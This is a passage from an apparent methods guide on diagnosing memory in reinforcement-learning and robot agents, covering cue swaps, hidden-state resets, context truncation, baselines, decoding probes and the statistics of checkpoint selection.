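| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Correct choices | 73% | 50% |
| Pairs correct in both directions with every seed | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

In the swap task, the two memories produced slightly different movements towards the same tray. Measuring only the difference between movements would have shown an effect in every pair, although none of the choices followed the memory. Scores for ordinary episodes are much higher, partly because a robot can correct a bad movement at its next decision and partly because the constructed situations may be rare there.

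Most errors in the first task involved one location. Mem-0 chose correctly 12% of the time when the block came from that location and 87% to 98% for the other three. Reporting accuracy separately for each cue would reveal such a pattern. The 73% average alone suggests a weak memory for all four locations.

Swapping can also disturb a network by creating an input that was absent from its training. Wang and colleagues found that noise in one old image could change an agent's choice 100 steps later, so a badly edited cue might have an effect unrelated to its meaning. A good control is to replace the cue with one of the same meaning from another episode. If swapping a left cue for a right one changes 90% of the choices, and swapping it for another left cue changes 5%, the cue's meaning explains most of the effect. Zhang and colleagues used a similar control, giving the robot two detours for each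 origin. It chose correctly about 75% of the time after either one, so the detour made little difference.

Gradients such as recall density can suggest which old observations to swap, but only the swap tests whether the choice follows the cue.

### Resetting or replacing the hidden state

To test whether a recurrent network carries the cue internally, the experimenter can reset its hidden state to the starting value halfway through the delay and let the episode continue. If accuracy falls to chance, the policy depended on something in that state. If accuracy stays high, the cue must also be available elsewhere, such as in the agent's position or its last action.

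The agent in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* reads up to 32 recent steps directly and carries older information in a short summary, which it rewrites every 32 steps. In a passive T-maze 128 squares long, it succeeded in every episode. Clearing the summary at every rewrite reduced its success to the level of an agent that always turns the same way, so its position and recent steps were not enough to choose the correct turn.

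Clearing the summary was harder to interpret in Count Recall. The intact agent answered 98.9% of questions correctly, and a separate agent trained without a carried summary answered 68.0%. When the first agent's summary was cleared, it scored well below 68.0%, because it had learned to rely on the summary and had no good strategy for an empty one so late in the game. Suppose its accuracy fell to 50%. That 49-point drop would overstate what the summary adds, because the agent trained without one scored only 31 points below the intact agent.

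An alternative is to insert the state from another episode with a different cue. This state is at least normal for the network, and it allows a more specific prediction, that the agent will make the choice appropriate to the other episode. When the researchers transplanted summaries in Key-to-Door, the agent then tended to go to the place where the key was hidden in the other task.

Zhang and colleagues compared replacement memories more fully. When they rebuilt each robot's own history, Mem-0 succeeded in 47 of 48 continuations and a second policy in all 48, so replacing the memory did little harm in itself. When they inserted a history that pointed to the opposite target, all 96 continuations failed by going to that target. Clearing the memory produced far fewer movements towards it, so the opposite history did more than remove information.

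Restoring what a reset removed is another useful check. In the swap task, Zhang and colleagues cleared the memory and let the robot continue for a while. It then succeeded in 6 of 36 episodes, compared with 26 without interference. Restoring one original 4,096-byte memory entry raised successes to 20. A general disturbance from the reset would have affected the episodes both with and without the restored entry, so the entry itself mattered.

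The same tests work for language-model agents that save notes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes runs split into three copies when the agent's context is first replaced. One copy kept its notes, another had blank notes, and the third had notes of similar length from a different task. Average success was 14.1 percentage points lower with blank notes than with the original notes, and 11.5 points lower with the wrong ones. Wrong notes lowered success nearly as much as blank ones, so the benefit came from the content of the original notes and not merely from having text to read. The agent's other files stayed in place, so these figures measure only what the notes added to them.

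### Cutting the context

Context truncation measures how far back a policy conditions on events. The experimenter gives the network only the last *n* steps and increases *n* until its choice matches the one it makes with the full history. A policy that solves the arrow task with locked buttons should score 50% with ten steps and 100% with eleven.

Cutting the context of a trained policy tests whether it uses older steps. To test whether the task can be solved without those steps, one can train a new policy with a short context, as Cherepanov and colleagues did when they set the context to 14 or 22 steps in MiniGrid-Memory. The two tests can give different results because a policy with a long context may ignore most of it.

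Truncation is easy to get wrong in a Transformer with several layers. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* includes a comparison agent in which each layer attends to the last 40 steps. Information can still travel further than that, because a later layer can read a step that has already absorbed information from an earlier one. With three layers, the reach is up to

3 · 39 = 117 steps.

To be sure that a step has no influence, the experimenter has to remove it from the raw input and recompute every layer.

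A shortened input can also be unfamiliar. A network that always saw an arrow at the start of its input in training may behave oddly if the input starts with a blank screen. Recurrent networks have the same problem, because truncation means resetting the network's state and replaying the last *n* steps. It is safer to keep the input at full length and replace everything before the last *n* steps with the beginning of another episode that had the other cue. The policy memory length, as Ni and colleagues define it, is greater than *n* if this replacement changes the action probabilities for any possible history. If the probabilities don't change in 100 test episodes, the policy may still depend on older steps in situations the test didn't include.

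### Testing delays absent from training

A policy trained with a delay of exactly 50 steps may have learned a response that works only at step 51. To check, the experimenter can train on several delays, such as 10, 20 and 50 steps, and test on others, such as 15, 35 and 100. Success at 15 and 35 would rule out a separate response for each trained delay. Success at 100 would also show that the policy can retain the cue for longer than the training delays. Shchendrigin and colleagues' agent remained as successful in corridors up to three times as long as those in training.

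Failure at 100 steps is harder to interpret because more than the age of the cue has changed. A Transformer may receive step numbers it never saw in training, and its window may contain more steps to choose from. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, agents trained on 500-step mazes had to keep finding goals in one maze for 4,000 steps. In the last 500 steps, the agent with a summary reached 26.6 goals on average, while a Transformer that kept its full history reached 0.8. Clearing that Transformer's memory at the start of each new attempt didn't prevent the decline, so having too many old records can't fully explain it.

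If the agent sees a clock, it helps to run the longer test twice, once with the true time and once with the clock rescaled to the range used in training. An agent that passes only with the rescaled clock has retained the cue but fails when the clock shows times outside that range.

### Comparing with memoryless and clock-only agents

As with the POPGym baselines, a memoryless agent's score shows how well an agent can do from the current observation alone, and a clock-only agent's score shows how much the step number adds. The best memoryless score can be above chance, so experimenters should train these agents on the actual task.

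Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, found that a robot could use elapsed time as a shortcut in a task that appears to require counting. The robot has to pick up and place a cube up to five times, then press a button. Its memory holds 32 camera frames spread evenly over the episode, each with a time stamp. In the training demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common number.

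The researchers then made the robot stand still for five seconds, twice per episode. It succeeded in 16 of 50 episodes, compared with 47 without pauses. All 16 successes came from episodes that required only one repetition. When the researchers kept the pauses but left their frames and elapsed time out of memory, the number of successes came within three of the result without pauses. The failures therefore came from what the pauses added to memory rather than from standing still.

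As expected, when the time stamps ran 1.5 times as fast without any pause, the robot pressed the button too early, and when they ran at half speed, it made extra repetitions. But removing the time stamps and training a new policy didn't solve the problem. Frames from the pauses still filled places in the evenly spaced memory, so the frames still contained information about how much time had passed. Hiding the step number is therefore not always enough to keep a policy from tracking time.

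### An order for diagnosing a failure

A low score calls for a few simple checks before anyone attributes it to forgetting:

1. **Can the agent do the task with the cue still visible?** Train the same design on a version that keeps the cue on screen until the choice, as POPGym Arcade does for whole games. If it fails there too, it has a problem other than memory.
2. **Does it see the cue and reach the choice point?** Count how often it does each, and calculate accuracy only for episodes in which it did both. If it rarely gets that far, start some episodes at the cue or give it a fixed route to the junction.
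3. **Can the cue be decoded from its hidden state?** Record the state at several points in the delay and train a simple classifier to predict the cue from it. If the cue can be decoded at first and not later, the network has probably lost it. If it can't be decoded even right after the cue, the network may never have stored it.
4. **Does the choice use it?** Replace the part of the state that carries the cue with the same part from an episode with the other cue. If the choice doesn't change, the network hasn't learned to act on what it stored.

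Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of episodes when the cue stays visible but in only 44% of 1,000 ordinary episodes. In those 1,000 episodes, it always sees the cue but reaches the junction only 800 times, and it turns correctly in 440 of those (55%). A classifier predicts the cue with 98% accuracy just after the agent sees it and 97% at the junction. This agent remembers the cue but hardly uses it, so a larger memory is unlikely to help. If the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 52% at the junction, forgetting would be the better explanation.

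Decoding tests should evaluate the classifier on episodes it wasn't trained on, because a linear classifier that reads a hidden state of 256 numbers can fit almost any set of left and right labels for 100 training episodes, even random ones. The experimenter should also train a classifier on the current observation, since a cue that is visible in the robot's position can appear in the hidden state without the network having remembered anything. If a linear classifier fails, the network may still store the cue in a form that only a more complex classifier can read.

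Decoding can show when an agent stores information. In the trained agent of Shchendrigin and colleagues, a new cue could be decoded from memory with 52% accuracy before a single write and 99% after it. But a network can hold information that doesn't affect its actions. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) tested for this by altering selected parts of a navigation agent's hidden state. An agent given a complete, well-adapted state typically settled on its route in about 50 steps. When the experimenters randomized the parts most strongly related to the task, it took about 250 steps, the same as without the inserted state. Altering the unrelated parts made no difference on this task.

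A network that passes the first check may still fail to learn the hidden version. Wang and colleagues note that their standard Transformer couldn't carry an episode's state from one training round to the next, as the recurrent networks could, and that it did poorly on tasks that required long memory. The training procedure limited this Transformer before its ability to retain information became the main issue.

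### Lucky checkpoints and differences between seeds

An agent that guesses between two buttons gets at least 16 of 20 test episodes right with probability

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The five numbers in brackets are the ways to get 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 right. A score of 16 is therefore good evidence against guessing if the experimenter tests one policy once. But training usually produces many checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network at different times. If there are 100 and their results are independent, the probability that at least one guesser reaches 16 is

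1 − (1 − 0.0059)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

Checkpoints from one run often behave alike, which usually makes the true probability lower. If all 100 always press left and face the same 20 episodes, they get identical scores, and the probability is back to 0.6%. An experimenter who has only these results could require at least 18 correct answers, which keeps the chance of any false success among 100 independent checkpoints to about 2%.

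It is better to choose a checkpoint on one set of episodes and report its score on another. A checkpoint that guessed luckily on the first set will score about 50% on the second. With 200 fresh episodes, it has about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60%.

For one of their tasks, Shchendrigin and colleagues report the selected checkpoint's success on 100 validation episodes. If they selected the checkpoint on those same episodes, the figures are somewhat too high. The best of 100 guessers would average about 62% on such a test, so selection couldn't account for scores near 100%, but it could affect a comparison between designs that differ by a few points. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* avoids this problem by testing each run's final checkpoint on 256 tasks kept out of training.

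More test episodes say more about a particular policy, but not about how reliably the training method produces good ones. That takes more seeds. If all three seeds succeed, a 95% lower bound on the method's success rate is

0.05^(1/3) ≈ 37%.

With ten successes out of ten, the bound rises to 74%. Researchers should list the result for every seed, including those that crashed. Ni and colleagues mention in a footnote that about 30% of their LSTM runs failed numerically at the longest delay in Passive Visual Match, and they left those runs out of the plots. Because these are training failures, omitting them and counting them as forgetting would be equally misleading.

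When an experimenter compares a policy with and without an intervention, using the same episodes for both makes chance differences smaller. McNemar's test then considers only the episodes whose outcome changed. After Zhang and colleagues restored the 4,096-byte memory entry, 15 episodes changed from failure to success and one changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur with probability

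2 · (1 + 16) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.05%.

Repeating an unchanged condition is a further check, because it shows how much results vary by chance. Zhang and An ran one condition twice and the results differed by 8 of 50 episodes, so they treat differences of fewer than about 10 episodes with caution. Physical robots can vary even more. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their memory swaps on a real two-armed robot, changing the random seed altered the planned joint movements about nine times as much as the swaps did.
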